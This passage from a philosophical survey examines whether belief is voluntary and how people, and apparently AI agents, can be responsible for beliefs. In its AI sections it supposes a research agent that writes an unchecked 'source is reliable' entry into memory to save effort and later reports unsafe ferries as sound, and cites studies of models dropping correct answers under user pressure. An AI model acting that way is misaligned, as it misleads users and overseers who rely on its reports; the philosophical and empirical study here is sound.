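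Williams's other argument was based on how beliefs about the world normally arise. People typically come to believe that a wall is white because it is white and their eyes are working. Williams thought that a state people could produce at will would lack this regular connection with the environment, and so would not be a belief. Bennett replies that beliefs must *usually* arise in this way, but that an occasional exception could still count as a belief because of how it combined with the person's desires and other beliefs to produce behaviour. That seems right, but if someone could set most of her beliefs to suit herself, it would be harder to see why they counted as beliefs.

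Bennett thought for a while that he could explain why belief is involuntary. A belief is a disposition, and a disposition can change only if something else changes, just as a fragile thing can become tough only through a change in its structure. He inferred that a person could acquire a belief only by aiming at some other change. Five of his friends pointed out that the same reasoning would make it impossible simply to raise an arm, since an arm always goes up in some particular way, and nobody intends every detail of it. A person also need not aim at the underlying change, because she may not know that there has to be one. Bennett admitted defeat. Pamela Hieronymi has since developed a different explanation, that believing something means settling the question of whether it is true, and the usefulness of the belief does not bear on that question. But philosophers still have no agreed proof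 that believing at will is impossible.

### Alston's case against epistemic duties

Alston raised the question of control in order to attack a theory of justification. On the *deontological* theory, a belief is justified if the person violates no intellectual duty in holding it. Odoj (2025), in *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism*, sets out his argument in three lines:

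1. If a person is obliged to do something, she must be able to do it.
2. People have no freedom over which beliefs they have.
3. So people can have no duties about which beliefs to have.

If there are no such duties, justification can't consist in fulfilling them. One could instead treat a bad belief as a malfunction, as Alvin Plantinga did. Odoj thinks this leaves people's indignation at bad beliefs puzzling, since they blame one another for beliefs but don't generally hold anyone responsible for how their organs work.

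Alston's argument may have consequences beyond theories of justification. *Against Doxastic Compatibilism* notes that the argument, if convincing, threatens the idea of responsibility for belief. Odoj thinks it would also affect blame for actions. If people have no influence over their beliefs and are entitled to act on them, it is hard to see how Clifford's shipowner did wrong by sending out a ship he sincerely thought was sound.

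Alston denied that people have direct control, or reliable long-range control, over their beliefs, but he allowed that they influence them. On his argument, the owner had no duty not to *believe* that his ship was sound, but he could still have had a duty to send for a surveyor. Alston did not think this was enough to save the deontological theory.

The theory's defenders can dispute either premise. Richard Feldman holds that people can have epistemic duties without voluntary control over their beliefs. Matthias Steup accepts that such duties require voluntary control, so he has to show that people have it.

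### Choosing when the evidence allows it

Voluntarists often begin with cases where the evidence is inconclusive. Carl Ginet describes a poker player who decides to believe that her opponent is bluffing, and a traveller who, fifty miles from home, decides to believe that he locked the front door. Roeber, in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, makes the idea more precise with what he calls equipollent cases. Someone walking towards a road sign at first sees only a blur and should have no opinion about what it says. From two feet away, they should believe that it says "Exit 15". Since the evidence improves gradually, Roeber thinks there must be a point along the way where it supports believing and suspending judgement equally well. Either attitude would be rational at that point, and he sees no reason why a person could not choose between them.

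Kurt Sylvan denies that the evidence ever allows this sort of choice. Roeber answers that if Sylvan is right, the resulting beliefs would be irrational, but people could still form them at will. He argues that control depends on the walker *thinking* that both attitudes are open to her.

It is less clear that the choice produces a belief. Suppose the traveller decides, for the sake of his holiday, that he locked the door. He may have become confident that he did, or he may only have resolved to stop thinking about it. If he would still ask a neighbour to check when she rang about something else, it seems more likely that he only resolved to stop thinking about it. Someone who denies that we can choose our beliefs can redescribe most of Ginet's examples in this way, as well as Roeber's walker, who may only have decided to take the next exit.

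Even if Roeber is right, equipollent cases would account for few of the beliefs for which people blame one another, because in a true equipollent case believing and suspending judgment are both reasonable, which leaves little to blame anyone for. Blame is more plausible when someone wrongly thinks that his evidence leaves him a choice. Clifford's shipowner, for example, might have told himself that the state of the hull was a matter of opinion.

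Some philosophers have looked for cases where choosing a belief makes it true. Rik Peels imagines a Dr. Transparent, who can read minds perfectly and promises someone $10 if she comes to believe within a minute that she will get $10. In Andrew Reisner's example, Alice predicts what number a machine will display, and the machine bases the number on her prediction. If she predicts a number *n* that is zero or more, it displays *n*/2 + 1. If *n* is negative, it displays *n*/2 − 1. A prediction of 6 would be wrong, because the machine would display 4. But 2 produces 2, and −2 produces −2, so Alice can believe either and be right.

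These cases avoid Williams's argument. He assumed that someone who could believe at will could do so whether or not the belief was true, but whichever number Alice settles on will be true. That same feature makes the cases of little use to anyone who wants to blame the shipowner, because his confidence could not make the ship seaworthy.

### Comparing beliefs with actions

Steup relies on compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Compatibilists usually say that an action is free if it meets some further condition, such as coming from a process that responds to reasons. Steup argues that most beliefs, not just special cases, meet the same conditions. When a juror weighs the testimony and concludes that the defendant is guilty, her conclusion responds to reasons and fits her other attitudes. A compatibilist who calls her vote free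 should also call her conclusion free. Steup thinks it arbitrary to count responses to practical reasons as free and responses to evidence as unfree, and he calls this preference "chauvinism".

Bennett can reply that voluntariness is responsiveness to practical reasons, so a person does something voluntarily if whether she does it depends on whether she thinks it worth doing. A bribe might get the juror to vote to acquit, but it won't convince her that the defendant is innocent. Steup can call this a difference in the kind of reason, not in freedom, and so far the dispute looks partly verbal. But if "voluntary" means only "responsive to reasons", Steup has not shown that anyone can choose a belief in the sense that Alston and Williams denied. He may have shown that responsibility doesn't require that sort of choice, which is a more useful result.

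Peels objects that responding to reasons would not be enough for responsibility either. Suppose someone's beliefs always respond properly to the evidence in front of her, but she can do nothing to affect them, either by gathering evidence or by improving her habits of thought. Peels thinks we would not hold her responsible for her beliefs. An AI system would be in much the same position if it always revised its opinions properly given what its operator supplied, but could not search for information or ask questions. If he is right, responsibility depends on the influence people have on their beliefs, which is also the basis of his own account of responsible belief.

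### Suspending judgement at will

Other voluntarists start from people's ability to stop and doubt. Brian Weatherson describes Mark, who sees a carton of orange juice in the fridge while writing a shopping list and concludes that there is juice. His roommate has put the carton back empty. Mark reproaches himself because this happens all the time in his student house and he could have stopped to consider it. Weatherson considers Mark's hasty belief voluntary. Danny Frederick goes further, arguing that people can suspend any belief they are aware of, since evidence is never decisive and they can always raise a doubt.

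Williams's argument is much less of a threat to the idea that we can suspend judgement at will. Someone who suspends judgement on whether the ship is sound doesn't take anything about the ship to be true, so she can know that she suspended judgement at will without undermining the suspension. Anthony Booth agrees that the conceptual arguments don't apply to suspension, but he holds that people who can't believe at will can't suspend judgement at will either. He thinks it would be odd for one inability to be conceptual and the other merely psychological, so he concludes that both are psychological.

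Buckareff takes direct voluntarism to cover suspending belief, so it matters whether Mark's control is direct. It probably isn't. Mark could have chosen to think about his roommates, but the thought might or might not have unsettled him. Frederick's gratuitous doubts raise another difficulty. A juror told to disregard a confession can leave it out of her reasoning, but she may remain just as confident that the man did it. Bennett similarly reads Descartes's remarks on withholding assent as describing an intellectual act, not how probable something seems.

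Still, it is easy to raise a doubt or to decline to dismiss one. Clifford's shipowner was already worried, so he only had to avoid dismissing the worry until someone had looked at the hull.

### What non-philosophers think

Philosophers have reached different conclusions through introspection, so some researchers have asked non-philosophers. John Turri, David Rose and Wesley Buckwalter (2018) gave participants short stories about people forming beliefs and asked them to rate how far they agreed that the characters could choose what to believe. Most agreed. The researchers concluded that belief is voluntary and that the concept of belief does not rule out believing at will.

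Nikolaj Nottelmann, Anthony Booth and Rune Lomholt (2023) doubted that the participants had direct control in mind. In their own studies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants tended to call a belief "chosen" even when the character had clearly acquired it indirectly. If people would say that a man who spent months reading one side's pamphlets chose his opinion, we can infer little from the word "chosen" about whether he could have formed that opinion just by deciding to.

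In 2020, Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin found that people think others have more voluntary control over their beliefs than they themselves have over their own. Cusimano and other colleagues found something similar in 2024. This may be because people can see the evidence that constrains their own beliefs, but not the evidence that constrains other people's. If so, they probably overestimate how easily others could have believed something else, and may blame them too readily.

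These studies bear a little on the conceptual question. If the ordinary concept of belief plainly excluded choice, people would probably find talk of choosing a belief odd, and they don't seem to. But the studies can't settle whether anyone has direct control, because the participants weren't drawing the distinction the question depends on. Most people could also be wrong about what minds can do, just as they could be about muscles.

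### Writing a belief into memory

Ma and Valton suggest that AI systems, or at least future ones, might have more voluntary control over what they believe than people have. They point out that an artificial agent can delete information from its memory, which people can't choose to do directly. They add that if responsibility increases with control, such a system might be more responsible for its beliefs than people are for theirs. Their doubts about whether present systems have the right kind of agency apply here too.

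However, deleting information is not the same as giving up a belief. Suppose the research agent investigating the ferries deletes its record of the cracked welds. If it has already concluded in its current task that the vessels are unsafe, it may go on planning their withdrawal. If the record was the only trace, the agent will begin its next conversation with no opinion about the welds. It would then resemble an owner who burns the surveyor's letter and takes a drug that erases his memory of the afternoon. That owner would have much more power over his opinions than real people have. But by Bennett's standard he would still lack direct control, since he would be using the burning and the drug as means to change his opinion.

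Agents can also add to their memories. Suppose an agent finds a trade journal on Tuesday that praises the ferries. Checking the journal's record would use up most of its remaining searches, and it has a draft to deliver. It writes "The source is reliable" into its memory, only because the entry will let it finish sooner. On Wednesday a new conversation opens with the memory file loaded, but without Tuesday's reasoning. The agent reads the entry, trusts the journal, and reports that the ferries are sound.

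The agent never believed at will, although it had a practical reason for an opinion and ended up with that opinion. On Tuesday it wrote a sentence, and if it would still have called the journal unchecked when a user asked, then it did not yet believe what it had written. On Wednesday it did believe it, but because it had read what looked like the result of an earlier check. The practical reason produced the belief only indirectly, through the writing, as in Bennett's pill case, and this is true however quickly the file loads.

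Suppose instead that the agent started to trust the journal on Tuesday, with its motive still in the text of the conversation. Williams's argument applies most directly to this version. The agent would have access to both the claim that the journal is reliable and the fact that it had adopted the claim without regard to its truth. Williams would say the resulting state could not be a belief. Someone who defines belief by its function might call it a very irrational belief, provided the agent really relied on it throughout its work.

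An engineer could also try to remove the intermediate step by building an agent whose memory file *is* its set of beliefs, because the file guides everything the agent does and nothing else contains its opinions. Changing an entry would then itself be changing a belief, just as raising an arm slowly is itself raising it. This may be the best prospect for direct control in a machine, but Williams's argument from the normal source of beliefs limits how far it could go. An occasional convenient entry might still count as a belief if the agent's entries nearly always followed the evidence, but if the agent regularly filled the file with whatever suited it, the file would be more like a list of settings.

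Alternatively, the agent may only have been accepting that the journal was reliable. *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) contrasts belief as a passive feeling with acceptance as an active policy, and it is normal to adopt a policy to meet a deadline. Williams's argument doesn't apply to acceptance, because someone can know that she adopted an assumption at will and go on using it. But the agent left out the word "assume", so on Wednesday it believed what it had only accepted on Tuesday, without ever deciding to believe it. An engineer who writes "bolt faulty" in a log as a precaution runs the same risk, since the next shift may take it for a finding.

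If the agent wrote the entry *in order to* believe it later, it is most like the man who goes to mass because Pascal's wager has convinced him, though its method is faster and probably more reliable. Williams objected to the morality of such schemes, not their coherence. *Belief is Involuntary* argues that policies such as joining a group of believers, practising self-suggestion or considering only the evidence on one side do not show that belief is voluntary. That seems right about the agent too. It has more powerful indirect control over its beliefs than people have, but no direct control as yet.

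Bennett had to stipulate that the Credamites forget, but the agent forgets its motive because the new conversation doesn't contain it. This makes it unclear whether the agent manipulated *itself*. If Tuesday's and Wednesday's conversations belong to one believer, it deceived itself. If they belong to two believers, Tuesday's misled Wednesday's, which is no more a self-deceiver than a passenger who trusted the shipowner's word. Either way, writing the entry was an act, so blaming whoever was responsible for it raises no special puzzle about belief.

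A developer could prevent the scheme by having the agent store its reason beside each entry. On Wednesday the agent would read that it had called the journal reliable to save searches, much as a Credamite might learn from a friend how she came by her belief. It could still use the journal as an assumption, but by Winters's principle it could not knowingly go on believing the entry unless it found evidence for it. If the agent read the motive, found no evidence and still trusted the journal as firmly as before, either it would be a counterexample to the principle or there would be reason to doubt that it had ever believed anything about the journal.

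## Responsibility for beliefs that are not chosen

Most philosophers who deny that people can believe at will still hold them responsible for their beliefs. They resolve the puzzle by rejecting Control, the claim that responsibility for a thing requires voluntary control over it. But people don't choose their headaches, and nobody blames them for those, so anyone who rejects Control has to explain why people are responsible for their beliefs but not for their headaches.

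### Settling a question

Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, starts from a point made by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. When someone does something intentionally, other people can ask her why, and they are asking for her reasons, not for the causes of her behaviour. "No particular reason" is a possible answer, just as "none" is a possible answer to the question of how much money she has in her pocket. But if she has no pockets, the question about money rests on a false assumption. Hieronymi thinks that a request for reasons also rests on an assumption, namely that the person has settled a question. Her argument then goes roughly like this:

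1. To believe that a ship is sound is to have settled for oneself the question of whether she is sound.
2. If someone has settled a question, others can rightly ask for the reasons, if any, that she took to settle it.
3. So others can rightly ask a believer for her reasons, and they are asking for considerations that bear on whether the ship is sound.
4. A person does something voluntarily when she does it by deciding to, and she could decide to do it for any reason that she thought made it worth doing.
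5. A reward might make it worth believing that the ship is sound, but it has no bearing on whether the ship is sound. Someone who finds the reward convincing has settled only a different question, which is whether the belief would be good to have.
6. So believing is never voluntary.

In Step 1, Hieronymi means only that someone who believes the ship is sound has a positive answer to the question of whether it is. The step doesn't add a hidden mental event to the belief. It supports both conclusions by explaining why people can ask for a believer's reasons and why nobody can adopt a belief simply because it would be useful.

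So far this makes believers answerable for their beliefs, which is a limited kind of responsibility. Hieronymi extends it to praise and blame by asking what people react to when they blame someone. She thinks they react to the person's mind, meaning what that person takes to be true, important or worth doing. That mind is made up of the person's answers to questions, including their beliefs. This is why a belief can be spiteful or generous as well as unjustified. The shipowner's confidence, for example, was part of how he regarded his passengers.

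Intentions also fail the test for being voluntary. Suppose a man's partner is unhappy that he doesn't intend to marry, and cares much more about his state of mind than about the legal arrangement. He would gladly have the intention if it didn't commit him to a wedding. But intending to marry means having settled whether to marry, and his reasons bear only on whether the intention would be nice to have. McHugh, in *Attitudinal Control*, adds that if people were not responsible for their intentions, it would be hard to see how they could be responsible for acting on them.

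Hieronymi also explains why Control seems so obvious. We can infer someone's priorities from a mess in the kitchen only if she made it or could have cleared it up, so voluntary control is what connects the mess to her mind. A belief needs no such connection because it is already part of her mind. Hieronymi accepts that people control their beliefs in another way, which she calls *evaluative control*. They exercise it by thinking about the hull and reaching a conclusion, without needing to think about their own beliefs.

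Her argument shows why a belief reveals something about the believer, but some believers may have had no way of arriving at a better belief, and holding them responsible could be unfair.

### Responding to reasons

If a brain injury left someone unable to care about other people's suffering, McHugh thinks we could judge her a bad person, but she wouldn't be responsible for her lack of sympathy, because she couldn't help it. He therefore connects responsibility to control, but denies that it has to be the kind of control people have over their actions. That kind would let people believe things for money, and he sees no reason why being answerable to standards of evidence should require being able to ignore evidence.

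He thinks it requires an ability to respond to reasons, and he takes its two parts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. *Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise reasons, or at least to have an intelligible view of them that changes with the situation. *Reactivity* is the capacity to adjust one's attitudes to the reasons one thinks one has. A person is responsible for a belief only if a mechanism of her own, such as perception, memory or reasoning, formed or sustains it and is both receptive and reactive to evidence.

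The test concerns what the mechanism would do in other circumstances, so even a belief formed by ignoring the evidence can pass it. Clifford's shipowner became confident through wishful thinking that his ship was safe. On McHugh's view, he can still be responsible for that confidence if, for example, a surveyor's report of rotten planks would have changed his mind.

McHugh uses the term *attitudinal control* for revising one's attitudes directly for reasons. For example, a woman who learns that her eyes are faulty can reason her way to doubting that the wall in front of her is white, without first intending to doubt it. Some revision has to be direct because intentions are attitudes too. If she needed an intention before she could form any new attitude, she would need another intention before that one, and so on, and her reasoning could never begin. Beliefs that arise automatically are also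 under her control, as long as she is disposed to confirm or revise them by reasoning.

McHugh and Hieronymi agree about ordinary believers and disagree mainly about those who can't do better. McHugh's view awkwardly implies that a dogmatic man comes closer to having an excuse the less any evidence could change his mind. McHugh can reply that merely irrational people are able to recognise contrary evidence, and that only those who can't, such as people with paranoid delusions, are excused. But whether someone is able to recognise it depends on which circumstances we consider, and there may be no sharp line between stubbornness and delusion.

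### Owning a belief

McCormick (2008), in *Responsible Believing*, also draws on Fischer's work but puts more weight on ownership. Osborne explains McCormick's developed view in *Doxastic Responsibility, Guidance Control, and Ownership of Belief*. On this view, a person has *guidance control* over a belief if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and she has taken responsibility for that mechanism. She takes responsibility gradually, as she grows up and comes to see herself as someone others can fairly praise or blame for the results. She need not do this consciously, but it shows when she accepts the expectation that she will keep her beliefs in line with her own judgements about what she ought to believe. McCormick thinks we blame people when they fail to use this "reflective competence".

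Osborne argues that the ownership condition excludes people who seem responsible, and he gives three examples:

- Jane has a disease that destroys her beliefs. Without her knowledge, her brother's computer copies them each morning and replaces any lost ones while she sleeps. Eventually all her beliefs come from a program for which she has never taken responsibility, but she still endorses them.
- Swampman springs into existence in a swamp, already able to reason and talk. He declares that human beings are his inferiors and ought to serve him. He has no past in which he could have taken responsibility for anything.
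- The members of an isolated society have beliefs, but no practice of evaluating one another's beliefs or taking responsibility for them.

Jane's case is less convincing than it looks. McHugh allows that a mechanism that sustains a belief can make it the believer's own, so Jane's everyday reasoning may make the copied beliefs hers, wherever they came from. Osborne admits that intuitions about Swampman may be unclear. The isolated society is the best of the three examples. If its members already understand responsibility for actions, it would be strange to exempt them from answering for a belief merely because nobody had thought to ask.

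McCormick replies that anyone who refuses to take responsibility gives up most meaningful relationships, and that few people would accept that loss. Osborne answers that if even a few would accept it, they could exempt themselves, and that the members of the isolated society could have plenty of meaningful relationships anyway.

Osborne proposes a weaker kind of ownership. A person owns a belief in this sense if she holds it for reasons she takes herself to have, or is disposed to take herself to have, and if it reflects a judgement she would endorse on reflection. Usually the judgement is that the evidence is good enough. Her history doesn't matter, and neither does her ability to change the belief by gathering more evidence. Osborne concedes that if "control" means only responsiveness to reasons, his kind of ownership may require it. In that case, his disagreement with McHugh is partly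 over whether to call such responsiveness control.

### A compulsive believer and a brainwashed one

Suppose a ship's engineer has just closed a valve. He can see that it is closed and agrees that he has every reason to think so, but he can't stop believing that it is open. McHugh would treat this like a repressed belief, or a prejudice that someone sincerely disavows but still has. The engineer recognises his reasons but can't react to them, so he isn't responsible for the belief in the ordinary way, though he might be obliged to do something about it. McCormick would excuse him too, because he can't bring the belief into line with his judgement. Osborne would say either that it isn't really a belief or that the engineer is too alienated from it to answer for it.

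Hieronymi's view is less clear here. If the engineer believes the valve is open, then he has settled that question, and a colleague can ask him why. "I have no reason" would be a terrible answer, but still an answer. She calls attitudes that result from phobias or hypnosis "difficult terrain", and says her argument needs only the uncontroversial cases. She could also deny that he has settled anything and call his state a fear. It seems right to excuse him, because his belief persists despite everything else he thinks.

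A brainwashed person's belief, however, may fit well with the rest of his mind. Imagine that a cult holds a surveyor captive for a year and convinces him that modern welds never crack. If the belief stays isolated from his other judgements, like a post-hypnotic suggestion, Osborne's account excuses him. But if he defends it with arguments, draws conclusions from it, and would endorse it on reflection, the account makes him answerable, because it leaves out how he came to be that way.

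McCormick and McHugh can appeal to ownership. McHugh says that a neural implant that secretly took over someone's behaviour would not be that person's own mechanism, and the cult's methods may not be the surveyor's own either. But if the surveyor's own reasoning now sustains the belief, and a photograph of a cracked weld would make him doubt it, he seems to meet McHugh's condition.

Hieronymi (2014), in *Reflection and Responsibility*, accepts this sort of result. Her example is the Betas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who lack the freedom to question the assumptions that shaped them. She thinks whoever made them this way has seriously wronged them, but that they are no less answerable for how they are. That seems right about the surveyor if we distinguish answerability from accountability. We can ask for his reasons and expect him to consider ours, while directing most of our resentment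 at the cult.

Training a language model is like the cult's work in that others shape the model's dispositions without its agreement. But the cult replaced an outlook the surveyor already had, and a model has no outlook when training begins. In this respect it is more like Swampman, or a child who picks up her parents' opinions. If getting an outlook from others were enough of an excuse, hardly anyone would be responsible for any belief.

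### Whether reflection makes people responsible

Many philosophers think that people, unlike cats, are responsible because they can step back from their own thoughts and change them. Hieronymi finds versions of this idea in Harry Frankfurt, Christine Korsgaard and T. M. Scanlon. Korsgaard holds that once we step back and look at an impulse, it no longer dominates us, and we need a reason to go along with it. The idea is attractive because it seems to let people control their minds the way they control their actions, by considering how a thing should be and then making it so.

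Hieronymi objects that being aware of something doesn't by itself give anyone control over it. She borrows Kant's example of a creature that can contemplate its happy condition while instinct governs everything it does. Reflection would give such a creature control only if it could also change what it observed. But changing one's thoughts to match a view of how they should be is an intentional action directed at oneself. The theory was supposed to explain why people are responsible for their intentional actions, so it can't assume that they are responsible for this one.

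A defender might say that reflection is a special activity, not an ordinary action. Hieronymi replies that the defender must then explain why this activity creates responsibility when first making up one's mind did not.

The defender could instead claim only that nobody is responsible for an attitude that she could not have examined and changed. Hieronymi partly agrees. Suppose a member of a prize committee is not supposed to know who the candidates are, but she stays for a conversation she should have left and learns that candidate four is Jones. Her colleagues can ask what evidence she has for this belief. They can also criticise her for having it at all, much as they might criticise her for her dog's behaviour, because she was supposed to manage what she learned. Hieronymi calls this second kind of responsibility *jurisdiction*, and agrees that it requires an ability to manage one's own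 mind.

She denies that the first kind requires it. Her example is a man with a deeply chauvinist outlook who lives where everyone accepts it and nobody has ever questioned him. He could not have done better by paying attention and trying harder, but he still shows disrespect to women, and she thinks they can resent him for it. His lack of opportunity would make a penalty unfair, but she argues that resentment is a reaction like distrust, not a penalty. It isn't unfair to distrust an unreliable person, even one who never had a chance to become reliable.

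The comparison with distrust doesn't fully answer the fairness worry, because people can distrust a rickety ladder without holding anything against it, and resentment does hold something against its target. Hieronymi has a better argument, which compares moral demands to a hymn. The composer writes it for a typical congregation and won't rewrite it for people who sing badly. Only those who can't sing at all are exempt. This may also reconcile her with McHugh, since the chauvinist has a mistaken view of other people's claims, whereas the woman with the brain injury may be unable to form one.

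Suppose a second process, a monitor, reviews the ferry agent's reasoning before the agent reports. On the reflective view, a monitor that could change the agent's conclusions might be what makes the agent a candidate for responsibility. McCormick would also want the agent to come to see itself as a fair target of praise and blame. For McHugh, a monitor matters only if it makes the agent's conclusions respond better to reasons.

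For Hieronymi, the monitor would mainly extend the agent's jurisdiction by giving the agent a new way to be negligent, such as skipping a check it could have run. The monitor would not make the agent answerable if the agent had not already settled a question about the ferries. The monitor's verdict is also a conclusion, so if responsibility for a conclusion always required a monitor, responsibility for the verdict would require another one.

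### Whether AI systems respond to reasons

McHugh's and McCormick's accounts both require responsiveness to reasons, and researchers can test for at least some of it in AI systems. Agolli describes a 2025 experiment in which Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues gave language models advice that contradicted their answers. To analyze confidence, the researchers used Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, then checked whether it changed that answer. Models were "exquisitely sensitive to contrary advice" below a sharp confidence threshold and abruptly became resistant above it.

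A sensible person also holds on to an answer more firmly when she is more confident of it, so we would expect roughly this pattern from a believer who weighs reasons. Two other results from the study fit less well. When the researchers showed a model its own earlier answer, the model became more confident in that answer, although having said something before is hardly new evidence for it. Models also gave contrary advice more weight than the rules of probability would recommend, as measured against a Bayesian benchmark.

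Contrary advice can also change an answer through pressure alone. Agolli cites studies by Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2024), in which models gave up correct answers when a user challenged them. In work by Jie Huang and colleagues (2024), models reviewed their own answers without outside feedback or new evidence, and they turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. These models are several generations old, however, and current ones may be less likely to abandon correct answers.

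In more recent work relevant to reactivity, Jiawei Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence models stated did not guide their decisions about whether to answer, even when the penalties for error made it best to abstain. Kumaran's later experiments suggest that *internal* confidence does drive such decisions, so a model's words and its behaviour may depend on different information.

Agolli proposes separating evidence from pressure by giving agents warnings that vary independently in correctness, the source's track record, and assertiveness. If the ferry agent responds to evidence, it should take a diffident inspector with an excellent record more seriously than a blustering one with a poor record. If it mostly responds to bluster, it is yielding to pressure. This is close to the test McHugh's account requires, because it shows what the same mechanism would do in different circumstances.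 The test is much easier to run on a machine than on a person, since researchers can rerun a conversation with only one thing changed.

### When an agent rejects its own conclusion

In Agolli's main example, an agent responds to reasons in two ways at once. The agent studies a software library and soundly concludes that one of the library's functions lets an attacker run commands. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that such investigations are usually defective, although it can't point to any error. This time the warning is misleading. The agent's *self-assessment*, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion. This is epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while judging that one's evidence does not justify believing it.

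Developers could require an agent to withdraw every conclusion that fails its self-assessment, a rule that Agolli calls the *veto*. The best argument for this rule comes from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's work on human reasoners. People usually can't tell misleading warnings from accurate ones, so if most warnings are accurate, they do best to heed them all.

Agolli tests this argument on 1,000 imaginary conclusions that have each drawn a warning. The reasoning was defective in 900 cases and sound in 100. Keeping a well-founded conclusion earns one point, keeping an ill-founded one loses a point, and giving a conclusion up scores nothing. An agent that gives them all up scores 0, and one that keeps them all scores 100 − 900 = −800. If the agent cannot tell the two kinds apart, the veto is clearly better.

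Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95 per cent of the well-founded cases and 5 per cent of the ill-founded ones. If it keeps only the conclusions that come with the signal, it keeps 95 good ones and 45 bad ones and scores +50. To get a positive score this way, the signal must be more than nine times as likely to accompany a well-founded conclusion as an ill-founded one, because there are nine times as many ill-founded conclusions. Here it is 19 times as likely. If the signal accompanied 80 per cent of the good conclusions and 10 per cent of the bad ones, the agent would keep 80 good and 90 bad, and would do better to give them all up.

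The self-assessment can't use this signal, but it has the result of a separate, fallible check. It approves a conclusion if that result is favourable and rejects it otherwise. The 1,000 cases then divide up like this:

| | Signal present: agent keeps the conclusion | Signal absent: agent gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-assessment approves** | 38 well-founded, 1 ill-founded | 2 well-founded, 19 ill-founded |
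| **Self-assessment rejects** | 57 well-founded, 44 ill-founded | 3 well-founded, 836 ill-founded |

The self-assessment is right about 920 conclusions, approving 40 well-founded ones and rejecting 880 ill-founded ones. But the agent gives up 836 of those 880 anyway. The veto changes the outcome only for the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of them. All 101 come with the signal, which usually means that the reasoning was sound, so they include 57 of the 60 well-founded conclusions that the self-assessment rejects. Enforcing the veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

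The self-assessment's objections are still useful. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 rejected in the self-assessment are ill-founded, compared with only one of the 39 approved. The agent could therefore keep using all of these conclusions in its reasoning but check the rejected ones before reporting them. If reported conclusions are scored the same way as kept ones and each check deducts a fifth of a point, the total score is 123.8, compared with 100 for reporting everything unchecked.

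Agolli's paper is about rationality and the design of self-correcting agents, not blame, and it doesn't claim that any current system works this way. Probes such as Orgad's detect whether an answer is correct, but the example requires a signal of whether the *reasoning* was sound. No study has measured such a signal or shown that it guides which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to the model's self-assessment.

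### Which part of the agent answers for the belief

If the ferry agent did work this way, though, it would keep believing the welds are dangerous even while assessing that belief as unjustified. It would then resemble the compulsive engineer, who also believes something he judges to be unsupported. But no evidence would change the engineer's mind, whereas in Agolli's example the agent gives up 95 per cent of its ill-founded conclusions.

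McCormick's and Osborne's accounts have trouble with this difference. McCormick wants believers to keep their beliefs in line with their judgements about what they ought to believe, and the agent does not do this in any of the 101 disputed cases. Osborne's weak ownership requires a disposition to endorse the judgement that the belief reflects, and the agent rejects that judgement in its self-assessment. Both accounts might therefore excuse the agent for beliefs that it holds because it is good at telling sound reasoning from unsound. McHugh's verdict depends on which part of the agent has the view of the reasons that counts as the agent's own.

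Hieronymi's approach handles this case better. The agent has settled both whether the welds are dangerous and whether its evidence justifies thinking so. It can be answerable for both conclusions even if it reached one well and the other badly. If a user asked why it thought the welds were dangerous, it could cite the inspection report. But it couldn't explain why it had discounted the warning, because the signal that led it to do so isn't available to the part of the agent that would have to explain.

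But this assumes that both answers belong to one agent. Agolli suggests an experiment that would help. Researchers would first change the signal but not the warning, to see whether this changes the agent's decision to keep its conclusion but not its self-assessment. They would then change the evaluator's record but not the signal, to see whether only the self-assessment changes. If both happened, the agent would have two states with separate grounds, rather than one state expressed inconsistently.

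The result would still leave open whether those states belonged to one believer, which depends partly on what they do in the rest of the investigation. If the belief guides the agent's plans, and the self-assessment leads it to qualify its report and ask for another inspection, it makes sense to question the agent as a whole. If the self-assessment comes from a separate product that only attaches a score to the finished report, the conflict is more like a disagreement between a surveyor and his supervisor.

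### Taking responsibility for an assertion

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady would deny that any part of the agent is responsible for anything. They argue that asserting something involves taking responsibility for it, and that machines can't take responsibility. A machine's statement can therefore give others the kind of reason for belief that a person's word gives only if some person accepts responsibility for it. They call the resulting problem a "testimony gap". On their view, if the agent reports that the ferries are sound and no person takes responsibility for the report, nobody has vouched for the ferries.

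A defender of machine answerability can reply that believers don't have to *take* responsibility to have it. The members of Osborne's isolated society never take responsibility for their beliefs, but it still makes sense to ask for their reasons. Beliefs also don't have to be asserted. Clifford's shipowner would have been answerable for his confidence even if he had never mentioned it to anyone. If an agent settles questions and revises its answers in response to reasons, people can ask for those reasons whether or not it can vouch for what it says.

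This reply works better for answerability than for blame. Osborne assumes that the members of the isolated society already understand responsibility in general, including for actions. Hieronymi's tentative explanation of why people don't resent their cats also suggests that blame requires more. She thinks a creature can show someone disrespect only if it can recognise that others could rightly expect something of it, and can count this among its reasons. A research agent can write fluently about what ferry passengers are entitled to expect, but that doesn't show that their entitlement is among its reasons for checking the welds. If it isn't, the company can still ask the agent why it called the ferries sound, and find fault with the answer, but resenting the agent would make no more sense than resenting a cat.

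## Control of belief through attention and inquiry

People can't simply decide what to believe, but their beliefs depend partly on what they decide to read, check and ignore, and whom they decide to ask. A shipowner who has ordered his clerks never to bring him complaints still responds to reasons quite well. He believes what his evidence supports, and a single complaint might change his mind, which is why he has made sure never to see one. If he is to blame for his confidence, it is because he earlier controlled what evidence would reach him.

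### The Influence View

Rik Peels bases responsibility for belief entirely on such decisions. He holds that people are *originally* responsible for the acts and omissions that influence their beliefs, such as gathering evidence or working on their intellectual habits, and *derivatively* responsible for the beliefs that result. In *The Influence View on Responsible Belief* (2018), Peels gives three conditions for being responsible for a belief:

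- The person holds the belief.
- She could have done something, or a series of things, such that if she had done it, she would not have held the belief.
- She has at least some intellectual obligations.

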